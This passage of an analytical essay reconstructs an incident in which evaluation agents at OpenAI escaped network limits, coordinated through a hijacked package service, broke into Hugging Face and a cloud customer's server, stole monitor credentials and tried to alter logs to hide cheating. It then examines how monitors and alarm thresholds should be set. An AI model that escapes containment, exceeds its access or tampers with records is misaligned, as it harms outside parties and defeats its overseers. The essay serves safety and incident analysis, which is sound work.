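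| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity | Staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline that day and repairs it; evaluations resume on 7 July | 6 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route | None; the next alert comes on 19 July | 3 |

The lead time is 46 days only if the harm is the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems. If any use of a stranger's account counts as harm, the first harm came about two weeks before the first warning. On 13 May, an agent in an unrelated training run used somebody else's exposed access token to look for a file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents used several such tokens to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July intrusion.

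### Where the 46 days went

Until 5 July, detection was fairly quick. The agents gained administrator rights over the package service at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, and the monitoring tool raised its alert the next day, less than 28 hours later. The service failed late on 4 July, and responders had opened a security incident by 19:50 the next day. The message board took longer to detect. An agent posted the first message on 12 May, and the internal team noticed the board two weeks later.

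OpenAI first contained the agents on 5 July, 40 days after the first warning, with 6 of the 46 days left. Those 40 days count as response time in the timeline, and most of them were spent interpreting the signals and passing them to people who could act.

On 27 June, responders correctly traced the network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but they may have considered activity that looks like hacking normal in a test of hacking ability. A more sensitive detector would not have corrected that judgement, because responders had already identified the activity.

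The decision mattered because the agents were still gaining control of the service. They already had administrator rights, but they did not gain lasting control until 29 June, when they first ran their own code on it. The run then continued until the service failed under the load.

A team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it again on 27 June. But when the company repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Without those earlier signals, the July failure looked more like a security flaw in one service. Had the leaders seen all three, they might have recognised a pattern of agents cooperating to get out. At Boeing, the result from the slow pilot in the simulator similarly never reached two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme.

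OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though it adds that this is clearer in hindsight.

### Eleven days without an alarm

After the repair, OpenAI's main problem was detection. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and the next alert came about eleven and a half days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face had ended six days before that alert.

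An alarm up to about 63 hours after the agents regained internet access would have left just enough time to prevent the break-in, if OpenAI had responded as quickly as it did on 19 July. The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 on 11 July, 76.5 hours after regaining access. In the 19 July response, nearly 13 hours passed between the alert and the removal of an administrator account that the agents had created that day.

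Another outside party, a customer of the cloud company Modal, had much less time. Before the agents entered Hugging Face, they took over a server that the customer was using for a similar hacking test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered command with full control of an outside server to 04:01 on 9 July, based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI puts the first code the agents ran on the customer's server at 08:30. To protect the customer, the alarm would have had to come within roughly 15 to 20 hours of the agents reaching the internet.

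Earlier signs included three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, soon after the repair, and another on 9 July that OpenAI's network controls blocked before the agent found a way around them. A blocked attempt is a useful signal because it shows what an agent is trying to do before it succeeds. OpenAI is now adding several independent controls that raise an alert when an agent tries to get around the network restrictions, whether or not it succeeds.

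### Whether stopping earlier would have helped

The repair of 5 July is the best evidence of what an earlier stop would have achieved. OpenAI shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they had used and restricted the requests they could make. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, the agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw and regained access to the internet.

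Suppose OpenAI had instead stopped the run on 27 June, made the same repair and resumed two days later. If the agents had again reached Hugging Face six days after the shutdown, they would have broken in on 3 July. That date is only illustrative, since finding a new flaw depends partly on luck. But an earlier stop followed by the same repair would probably have affected the timing of the intrusion more than its likelihood.

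To keep the agents from reaching Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had to deal with the reasons they kept looking for a way out. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's own evaluations, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had longer to work on a problem. Fixing one flaw would not have removed their reasons to search for another while they still had tasks they could not solve, plenty of time and a shared service to explore.

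OpenAI found that training had rewarded the research model for solving tasks by probing its environment in unintended ways, and that this became more common during one of the training runs used to produce it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

The May warning, unlike the later ones, came before OpenAI started training the model that appears to have driven the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's presentation at a security conference, dates the start of training for this "highly persistent" model to 11 June. During training, the model had access to the package service and to messages that earlier agents had left there. If OpenAI had removed the message board by 11 June, the model might have learned less of this behaviour. That left 16 days after the first warning to remove it, not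 46. Removing it might not have been enough, because OpenAI believes the agents partly generalised from an official collaboration tool it had trained them to use.

OpenAI could also have contained the agents without understanding all this. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym completely and initially cut all outgoing network access from the research environment's workloads. It later removed the package service from that environment. These measures didn't depend on knowing which flaw the agents would find next, so they would probably have worked on 27 June or 5 July too. But they would have interrupted a lot of legitimate research, which is hard to justify to anyone who thinks the problem is a single flaw.

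### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face had no access to the earlier signals, so it could not have detected the agents before they arrived on Saturday 11 July. For the first eleven and a half hours, the agents extracted information but ran no commands of their own. They ran their first command at 16:07 UTC, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker process to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face therefore had about a day from the first leak to detect the agents and shut them out before they gained that access.

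Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which dates the last recovered action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. That was about 58 hours after the first leak. By then, Hugging Face's security team had cut the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give the time of detection, so outsiders cannot divide the 58 hours exactly into detection latency and response. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If it did so on Monday, detection took about two days and the response took only hours.

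Hugging Face credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security signals and find connections between them. But noze reports that, according to the company's later timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated too low in severity and nobody connected them while it was under way. Both accounts could be true if the system connected the signals only near the end.

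The signals were hard to connect because there were so many. The agents carried out 7,677 of the recovered actions on 11 July alone, an average of more than five a minute. A person who needed a minute to assess each action could not have kept up. Most actions failed and the successful ones were hidden among them, Hugging Face explains in timeline extracts that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

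The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't say whether the timing affected its decisions, but a company that measures response times only on weekdays could easily underestimate them.

### The hours after the alert of 19 July

The alert that led OpenAI to its role in the intrusion didn't come from the intrusion. It came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody saw a connection. OpenAI already knew that somebody's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had said so publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison dates this contact to 16 July.)

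OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents made much of their progress in between.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath the package service |
| 16:48 | Agents create an administrator account |
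| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the account |

OpenAI began stopping runs on the evening of 19 July, but it dates its initial containment to 20 July, when it made the broader changes. That day it also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

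The six days between the end of the intrusion and the alert could easily have been longer. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that Sunday, the company would have had to wait for another signal, possibly from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence.

OpenAI has since set a much shorter response time. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, and for the most severe alerts it pages somebody at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, these time limits would have meant a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

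Under the rule, agents also now stop when staff are uncertain, unless somebody can show that the alarm is false. The activity on 27 June was real, so staff could hardly have dismissed the alert as false, but they might still have argued that the behaviour was normal for a hacking test. OpenAI is writing severity rules that should leave less room for that argument by covering attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI has not yet reported how often its staff meet the 30-minute targets, and it is still building the tools that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page.

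### A model that needed one hour

The agents reached Hugging Face about three days after they reached the internet, but OpenAI had already seen a case that left much less time to intervene. Its earlier long-running model took an hour to find a way out of its environment and publish its result on GitHub. (OpenAI doesn't say that this model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion.) A response as slow as the one on 19 July would have come more than four hours too late. Even the new one-hour response target would leave no margin if the monitor raised the alarm at the model's first attempt.

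OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already used the idea. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, for example, found the post while another company was testing the model, and built the idea into its own contest entry. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials but couldn't recover the private data the agents had copied.

After such incidents, OpenAI built a trajectory monitor that can pause a session. By 20 July it had been in use for several weeks, so it wasn't a response to the Hugging Face intrusion. It was a suitable kind of monitor, but it watched employees' internal use of the long-running model. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and gave much less coverage to the evaluations from which the agents escaped.

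### How far the replay test can be trusted

OpenAI warns that when it replayed past incidents to test the monitor, the model didn't necessarily attempt the same misaligned action, because its behaviour is partly random and the original environments were hard to reconstruct. When the model behaved well in a replay, the monitor had nothing to catch, so the result depends on how those runs are counted. The replayed sessions also all came from cases where something had gone wrong, so the test can't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

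In one of the low-severity incidents that the safeguards missed, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, began to explore its user's other machines, and tried but failed to enter machines belonging to other employees. This did little harm, but early signs should not be ignored because they are minor, since the agents' first messages in May were harmless requests for a missing file. A test of warning time should therefore also record what a missed action could lead to.

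OpenAI has had no serious case of the model getting around its safeguards since it restored access. That is encouraging, but it covers only a few weeks of limited use.

### Earlier alarms and the decision to stop

OpenAI has since extended reasoning monitors to training runs and evaluations of its frontier models. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If OpenAI met its new target of pausing within an hour of detection, that would have left ample time to intervene. This claimed lead time is less certain than a measured one, because OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident and gives no false alarm rate.

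The monitor also needs reliable records. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. But on 19 July the agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool, so those logs need protection from the agents too.

Paging somebody a day ahead would not have been enough by itself, because on 27 June staff had 14 days of warning, investigated the right run and still let it continue. A check that can block actions depends less on staff judgement. OpenAI offers one in its coding product, where a second model reviews requests for extra permissions and either blocks a risky action or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI had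 not used it in the evaluations, which it ran without many of its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

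## Estimating lead time and choosing the threshold

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning in a single incident. To set a threshold, an operator needs the same estimate for every kind of violation an agent might commit, including those the monitor would miss, and needs to know how many harmless runs the threshold would interrupt.

### The share of violations flagged in time

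Published results often give the average warning for only the violations a monitor detected. SafetyDrift, for example, reports an average of 3.7 steps. Such an average excludes missed violations, so it can improve when the monitor gets worse. Suppose a monitor detects ten violations 200 seconds ahead and ten 20 seconds ahead, an average of 110 seconds. If the operator raises the threshold and the monitor then misses the ten violations with short warnings, the average rises to 200 seconds, although the monitor detects half as many violations.

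A maximum lead time is even less informative, because it doesn't show how early a typical warning came. *ProbGuard*, the current version of Wang and Sun's paper, reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds in advance at a threshold that raised no false alarms, but a typical warning could have come only one second in advance.

A better main measure divides the useful warnings by all the violations that occurred:

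timely share = violations flagged with at least the required lead time ÷ all violations

Missed violations and late alarms both count as failures. The required lead time isn't a single number, however, because some responses are much slower than others. Suppose reviewers take 30 seconds to respond to half of all alarms, 90 seconds to another 30%, and 240 seconds to the remaining 20%. Revoking the agent's access takes a further 10 seconds, so the required lead time is 40, 100 or 250 seconds, with an average of 100. Five violations then occur:

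| Violation | Lead time | Chance that the response comes in time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 240 s | 80% |
| B | 150 s | 80% |
| C | 110 s | 80% |
| D | 30 s | 0% |
| E | No alarm | 0% |

The four detected violations have an average lead time of 132.5 seconds, and the average time required is 100 seconds. The expected timely share is 48%, because one response in five takes too long even for A. Comparing each violation's lead time with the average requirement would give 60%, since A, B and C all exceed it. The 48% estimate assumes that people respond at the same speed however long the warning is, and the takeover experiments with drivers showed that this isn't always true.

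Lead time should be measured in seconds, because steps don't convert to seconds at a fixed rate. An agent may spend a minute drafting a message and one second sending it, so assuming an average of 8 seconds per step can overstate the time left once the draft is finished. In an example from *ProbGuard*, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on, and that limit doesn't depend on how many actions the robot takes. Operators whose logs record the time of every step can measure lead time directly.

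### Recorded runs and the violations nobody found

The most direct way to estimate lead time is to collect recorded runs that ended in a violation and have people mark when the harm occurred. The operator then runs the monitor on each log and notes when it would have raised an alarm. Repeating the test on safe runs gives the false alarm rate. This method assumes that the labels are right and that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

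The moment of harm is easier to label than the first sign of danger. Someone who knows that a run ended in a leak may see a warning in a step that looked ordinary at the time. This hindsight bias distorts detection latency more than lead time. An operator can check for it by having a second person label part of each run without knowing how it ended.

The records also leave out violations that nobody noticed. Suppose a monitor flagged 60 violations last month and the operator knows of no others, so it appears to have caught them all. The operator then picks 300 of the month's 9,000 unflagged runs at random, examines them closely and finds three violations. That suggests about 90 in all the unflagged runs, so the monitor would have caught 60 out of 150, or 40%. An estimate based on three cases is rough, and the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 260, but even 20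 would mean the monitor caught about 75% of violations rather than all of them.

### When an intervention hides the outcome

When a monitor stops an agent, it also removes the evidence of how much warning it gave. Winder and Kuchar (2000) describe the same problem in aviation in *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention*. Pilots change course after an alert, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and it may be hard to tell whether the alert was false.

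Suppose 100 runs reach a risky state. In the first minute, 10 of them commit a violation, and at the end of that minute the monitor halts another 20. Of the 70 that continue, 14 commit a violation in the second minute. Counting the halted runs as safe gives a risk of 24% within two minutes. Leaving them out gives 24 out of 80, or 30%.

Time-to-event analysis deals with this by calculating the risk in each minute among the runs still going. Medical statisticians use it for patients who leave a trial before it ends. Here the risk is 10% in the first minute and 20% in the second:

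risk within two minutes = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

The method assumes that the halted runs were no more dangerous than those that continued, but a good monitor halts the most dangerous runs. Without further evidence, the operator knows only that the risk was between 24%, if none of the 20 halted runs would have committed a violation in the second minute, and 44%, if all of them would have. Runs that finish safely can't commit a violation later, so an analyst who treats them like halted runs will overstate the risk, much as SafetyDrift's chain does.

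In a test environment where nothing can do lasting damage, the operator can narrow the range by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue. Because the sample is random, it represents all flagged runs fairly, and the operator can use it to estimate how often a violation follows an alarm and how soon.

Replay can do something similar for a single run. The operator saves a copy of the agent's environment at the moment of the alarm and runs 20 isolated copies from that point. If 12 commit a violation, the risk at the alarm was about 60%, and the times from alarm to violation in those 12 give a spread of lead times. This works only if the copies, including any outside website or person the agent was dealing with, behave like the original. OpenAI had trouble with this when it tried to recreate its earlier incidents. Running a new monitor on an old log avoids that difficulty, but it can't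 show what the agent would have done after an intervention.

### Simulating rare failures

Serious violations may be too rare to collect, so engineers simulate them. Because the engineers choose when each fault begins, they can measure detection latency exactly.

Carpenter and Kuchar (1997), in *A Probability-Based Alerting Logic for Aircraft on Parallel Approach*, used simulation both to set a threshold and to test it. When two aircraft land side by side on parallel runways, one may mistakenly turn towards the other, an error they call a blunder. They simulated many possible paths for the straying aircraft while the other turned away. The system issued an alert if the risk of a collision during this escape reached a set limit. They chose a limit of one accident per 1,000 blunders that trigger an alert, which was the estimated safety level of an existing system.

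Carpenter and Kuchar then tested the alerts on several kinds of blunder, including gentle turns, sharp changes of heading and fake blunders. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one blunder in 250 ended in an accident, four times the limit they had designed for. They identified the scenarios that caused trouble and concluded that they could correct the alerting rules. An operator should therefore test a threshold on cases other than those used to set it.

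According to Winder and Kuchar, the researchers' estimate also assumed that the threatened aircraft would make a perfect escape manoeuvre. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) reports that real pilots sometimes delay their response or don't follow the command exactly. If the threshold leaves just enough time for a perfect escape, the alert will come too late for these pilots.

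The equivalent for an agent is to plant a false instruction in a web page or a wrong answer in a tool's reply, then measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. This tests only the failures that engineers think of, and a monitor may learn to recognise planted failures, as AgentForesight possibly did.

### Working backwards from the harm

None of these methods directly finds the point of no return. Backward reachability does so by starting from the harm and finding every state from which it is too late to recover. Engineers first list the harmful states. They then add any state from which every available corrective action could still lead to a state already on the list, and repeat this until the list stops growing:

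new list = old list + states from which every corrective action could lead into the old list

Suppose a bank completes a payment 5 minutes after an agent submits it, and cancelling takes 2 minutes. The point of no return is 2 minutes before completion, because any later cancellation would finish too late. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds to decide must therefore receive the alarm at least 3.5 minutes before completion, which is within 1.5 minutes of submission. The operator can calculate this without predicting the agent's behaviour.

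The result depends on an accurate model of the system. If the bank's cancellation service is sometimes unavailable, the payment may be impossible to stop from the moment the agent submits it, and the list has to include that possibility. The number of states also grows very fast with the number of facts needed to describe the system. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion possible states, and an agent with a web browser can't be described by 30 facts. The method therefore suits the recovery side of the problem, where an operator can find out how long it takes to cancel a payment or how long a backup lasts. The automatic recovery system in fighter aircraft works because the whole problem is of this kind.

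### Forecasts with a stated error

In predictive runtime verification, the monitor uses a model of the system to rule out some possible futures. Suppose an agent has scheduled a database for deletion at midnight, the rules require a backup first, and the backup service closes for the night before making one. No remaining sequence of events includes a backup, so a predictive monitor can raise the alarm as soon as the service closes, while an ordinary monitor reports the violation at midnight.

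Ferrando suggests that when nobody has written such a model, a language model could propose likely continuations of a run for a formal monitor to check. If the suggestions proved unreliable, the system would discard them and return to ordinary monitoring. He cautions that querying a language model may take too long when the monitor has to act fast. This is a proposal for research, with no measurements of how much warning it would add.

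*ProbGuard* makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so it works for a language model or a conventional program. But its probabilities describe the agent that produced the recorded runs, so an operator who upgrades the agent has to collect new runs or accept that the forecasts may be wrong by an unknown amount.

Conformal prediction puts a limit on such errors even if the model is wrong. It needs calibration cases, which are past cases that were not used to build the monitor. Suppose an operator has 99 recorded violations and needs 146 seconds of lead time, as in the invented example of the human reviewer.

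1. For each violation, find the highest risk score the monitor gave at any time up to 146 seconds before the harm. Any later score would have come too late.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the warning threshold at the tenth lowest score.

If the next violation comes from the same source as these 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10%, so on average the monitor will flag at least 90% of new violations in time. This holds even if the risk scores are poor, but the threshold must then be very low, and the monitor will raise many false alarms.

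The 90% target is an average over all violations. If nine in ten violations are leaked emails and the rest are deleted backups, a monitor could meet the target by flagging every leak and no deletions. An operator who cares about deletions has to calibrate the threshold on them separately, which requires enough recorded cases of each kind.

The guarantee also fails if new cases stop resembling the old ones, which can happen when the developer releases a new model or someone deliberately tries to evade the monitor. Ferrando points to monitors that estimate the extra uncertainty when the data change, and considers them directly relevant to language models facing unfamiliar or hostile prompts. But allowing for more uncertainty means lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

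### Kuchar's curve

Designers disagree about what should trigger an alarm in the first place. Winder and Kuchar compared three systems for parallel landings, each based on a different idea:

- The Precision Runway Monitor alerts controllers when an aircraft enters, or is about to enter, a forbidden strip between the runways. The trigger is a departure from normal procedure.
- A NASA design predicts the paths of both aircraft and alerts if they could nearly collide within a set time.
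- The MIT design that Carpenter and Kuchar developed alerts when a safe escape is about to become too risky.

An agent's monitor could likewise raise an alarm when the agent uses a tool outside its task, when a forecast predicts a leak, or when it will soon be too late to prevent one by halting the agent. Winder and Kuchar argue that each approach prioritises one aspect of performance, and designers then add rules to fix the others until the system becomes needlessly complex. They recommend considering all the goals from the start.

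James Kuchar had published a way to compare such systems in 1996. At a given moment in a dangerous encounter, the designer simulates many futures in which the system alerts now and many in which it never alerts. The share of the first group that ends without a collision is the probability of a successful alert. The share of the second group that ends without a collision is the probability that the alert was unnecessary. In an invented encounter, the results might be:

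| Time of the alert before the possible collision | Collisions after an alert | Collisions without an alert | Successful alert | Unnecessary alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 0.1% | 5% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 25 s | 2% | 30% | 98% | 70% |
| 10 s | 40% | 90% | 60% | 10% |

Successful alerts can be plotted against unnecessary ones as a curve, with successful alerts on the vertical axis. Alerting early gives a point near the top right, and waiting moves the point down and to the left, with fewer of both kinds of alert. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare place the ideal system in the top left corner, where every alert succeeds and none is unnecessary. Real systems usually don't reach that corner because the future is uncertain.

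Changing the threshold only trades unnecessary alerts against collisions, but better information can reduce one without increasing the other. When Carpenter and Kuchar added rules that took altitude into account, unnecessary alerts fell by almost 40% and the collision rate stayed the same. Giving the system a choice of two escape manoeuvres made almost no difference.

*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) applies the method to cars. It builds the curve from models of the sensors, the vehicle and the human response, so designers can compare sensors or test whether braking works better than swerving. Because the model includes the human response, drivers who react more slowly produce a worse curve even if the sensors detect danger just as early.

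Few operators have a simulator that predicts an agent's behaviour this well, but they can draw a similar curve from recorded runs by plotting the timely share against the share of safe runs that triggered an alarm. *Conditional probabilities, relative operating characteristics, and relative operating levels* (1999) describes much the same plot for forecasts in general, based on the proportions of events and non-events that had a warning. It adds that people receive a warning before they know the outcome, so they also benefit from knowing how likely the event is.

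### How many false alarms a prevented harm is worth

Suppose an operator tests two thresholds on 100 runs that contain a violation and 10,000 safe ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged in time | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,200 | 500 |
| False alarms per timely warning | 15 | 12.5 |

The low threshold gives 40 more timely warnings and 700 more false alarms. If every timely warning prevents the harm, the operator pays 17.5 false alarms for each additional harm prevented:

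break-even value = extra false alarms ÷ extra timely warnings = 700 ÷ 40 = 17.5

The low threshold is better if one harm is worse than 17.5 false alarms. If one harm is only as bad as 12.5 to 17.5 false alarms, the high threshold is better. Below 12.5, neither is worth using, because even the high threshold's false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents. If a false alarm costs £5 in reviewers' time and delayed work, these limits are £62.50 and £87.50. Leaking a customer database costs far more than £87.50, but putting a meeting in the wrong room probably doesn't.

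The best threshold depends heavily on how common violations are. If the same 10,000 safe runs came with only 10 violations, the low threshold would flag 8 in time and the high one 4. The number of false alarms would stay the same, so the break-even value would rise to 175. As with the text classifiers, a threshold chosen on a test set with many violations may be much too low for ordinary work.

If there are more than two thresholds to choose from, the operator can keep lowering the threshold as long as each additional timely warning is worth the false alarms it brings. ACAS X makes a more elaborate version of this comparison for each aircraft encounter.

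The calculation treats all false alarms as equal, but they rarely are. In the simulations by Carpenter and Kuchar, more than 80% of unnecessary alerts came in encounters where the aircraft would have passed within 1,000 feet of each other, so the alerts may have been justified. An alarm about an agent that was one click from sending the wrong file may be similarly useful, because it reveals a fault that somebody can fix. Other false alarms are harmful. Winder and Kuchar note that an unnecessary alert may cause an accident. An operator who knows of such cases should give them their own cost rather than the average of £5.

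### How false alarms slow the response

The sum also counts the 1,200th false alarm as no worse than the first. Suppose all these runs take place in one 40-hour week, and a single reviewer spends 90 seconds on each alarm. The low threshold produces 1,280 alarms, including both false alarms and timely warnings, which take 32 hours to review. The high threshold produces 540, which take 13.5 hours. The reviewer can finish in both cases, but an alarm often arrives while an earlier one is still open.

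If alarms arrive at random and the reviewer takes them in order, the average wait follows from a standard formula for queues:

average wait = share of time busy × time per alarm ÷ (2 × share of time free)

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time the reviewer is busy | 80% | 34% |
| Average wait before the reviewer starts | 180 s | 23 s |

The low threshold adds three minutes to the average response, so some of its 80 warnings come too late. Suppose the wait makes 30 of them late, along with 5 of the high threshold's 40. The low threshold then prevents 50 harms instead of 35, and the break-even value rises from 17.5 to about 47 false alarms. Splitting the alarms at random between two reviewers would cut the average wait at the low threshold to 30 seconds. Pausing each agent until somebody answers would keep the wait from making any warning late, but it would cause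 long delays to harmless work.

Alarms also tend to come together, which makes the wait longest when time matters most. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that an excessive number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the displays gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Because there were so many causes, nobody can say how much difference fewer alarms would have made. But these alarms came during a real emergency, so reducing false alarms is not enough to prevent too many alarms from arriving at once. If an agent triggers 50 alarms in one run, they should appear to the reviewer as one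 case.

People also learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. They seldom know the threshold or the monitor's published accuracy, but they notice how often an alarm is right. In the example, alarms are right 6% of the time at the low threshold and 7% at the high one, so either way a reviewer would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. The radar operator was looking away when the ship's threat detector flashed a warning, and somebody had reportedly switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeping bothered him.

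An experiment on this effect has to measure performance on the person's main job as well as the response to alarms, because someone who ignores most alarms may do the main job very well, and someone who checks each one at once may neglect it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots perform a tracking task that stood in for flying while an imperfect system warned them of nearby traffic. Their two experiments tested how the alarm threshold, the sense used to perceive the alarm and the number of alert levels affected both tasks.

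The operator therefore has to measure response time in a test with the same rate of false alarms that reviewers will face in practice. If every alarm in the test is real, the measured times will be too short. The operator should repeat the test and recalculate the timely share whenever the threshold changes.

### Matching the monitor to the agent

Partnership on AI recommends stronger monitoring as an agent's actions become higher-stakes and harder to undo, and as its affordances (what its design allows it to do) increase. Each of these three factors affects a different part of the calculation.

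| Factor | Calls for stronger monitoring | Calls for less | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handling sensitive personal data; altering critical code | Scheduling; summarising | Changes how many false alarms a prevented harm is worth |
| Reversibility | Payments, deletions, outgoing messages | Work in a test environment | Changes when the harm becomes final |
| Affordances | Free choice of tools; memory that lasts across sessions | Fixed tools and workflows | Changes how well past runs predict new ones |

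The last column is an interpretation, since Partnership on AI grades the factors in words. An operator still has to turn them into seconds and estimates of harm. If a mistaken calendar entry is as bad as five false alarms, neither threshold in the example is worthwhile, and the user can correct the entry. If an agent makes payments and a wrong one is as bad as 2,000 false alarms, the low threshold is clearly worthwhile. But it still fails to flag 20 out of 100 violations in time, which is a reason to add a blocking check on each payment.

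Partnership on AI warns that running a monitor can also cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its users or miss critical failures. It calls for more technical research and regulatory guidance on how to design and evaluate monitors.

A single minimum lead time would be hard to set in such guidance. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping can specify 10 seconds because it covers one task, on one type of road, with a driver in the seat. In the invented example, the reviewer needed 146 seconds of warning to stop the same agent that the automatic halt could stop with one second of warning. A regulator could instead require operators to show how they calculated their own lead time.

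Ferrando notes that the EU AI Act and the safety standards for cars and aircraft software require structured evidence of safety. He argues that certification should also accept evidence collected while a system runs, because nobody can fully verify a language model's internal workings beforehand. For a monitor, the most useful such evidence would be the timely share, the number of false alarms at the same threshold, and the full range of response times.
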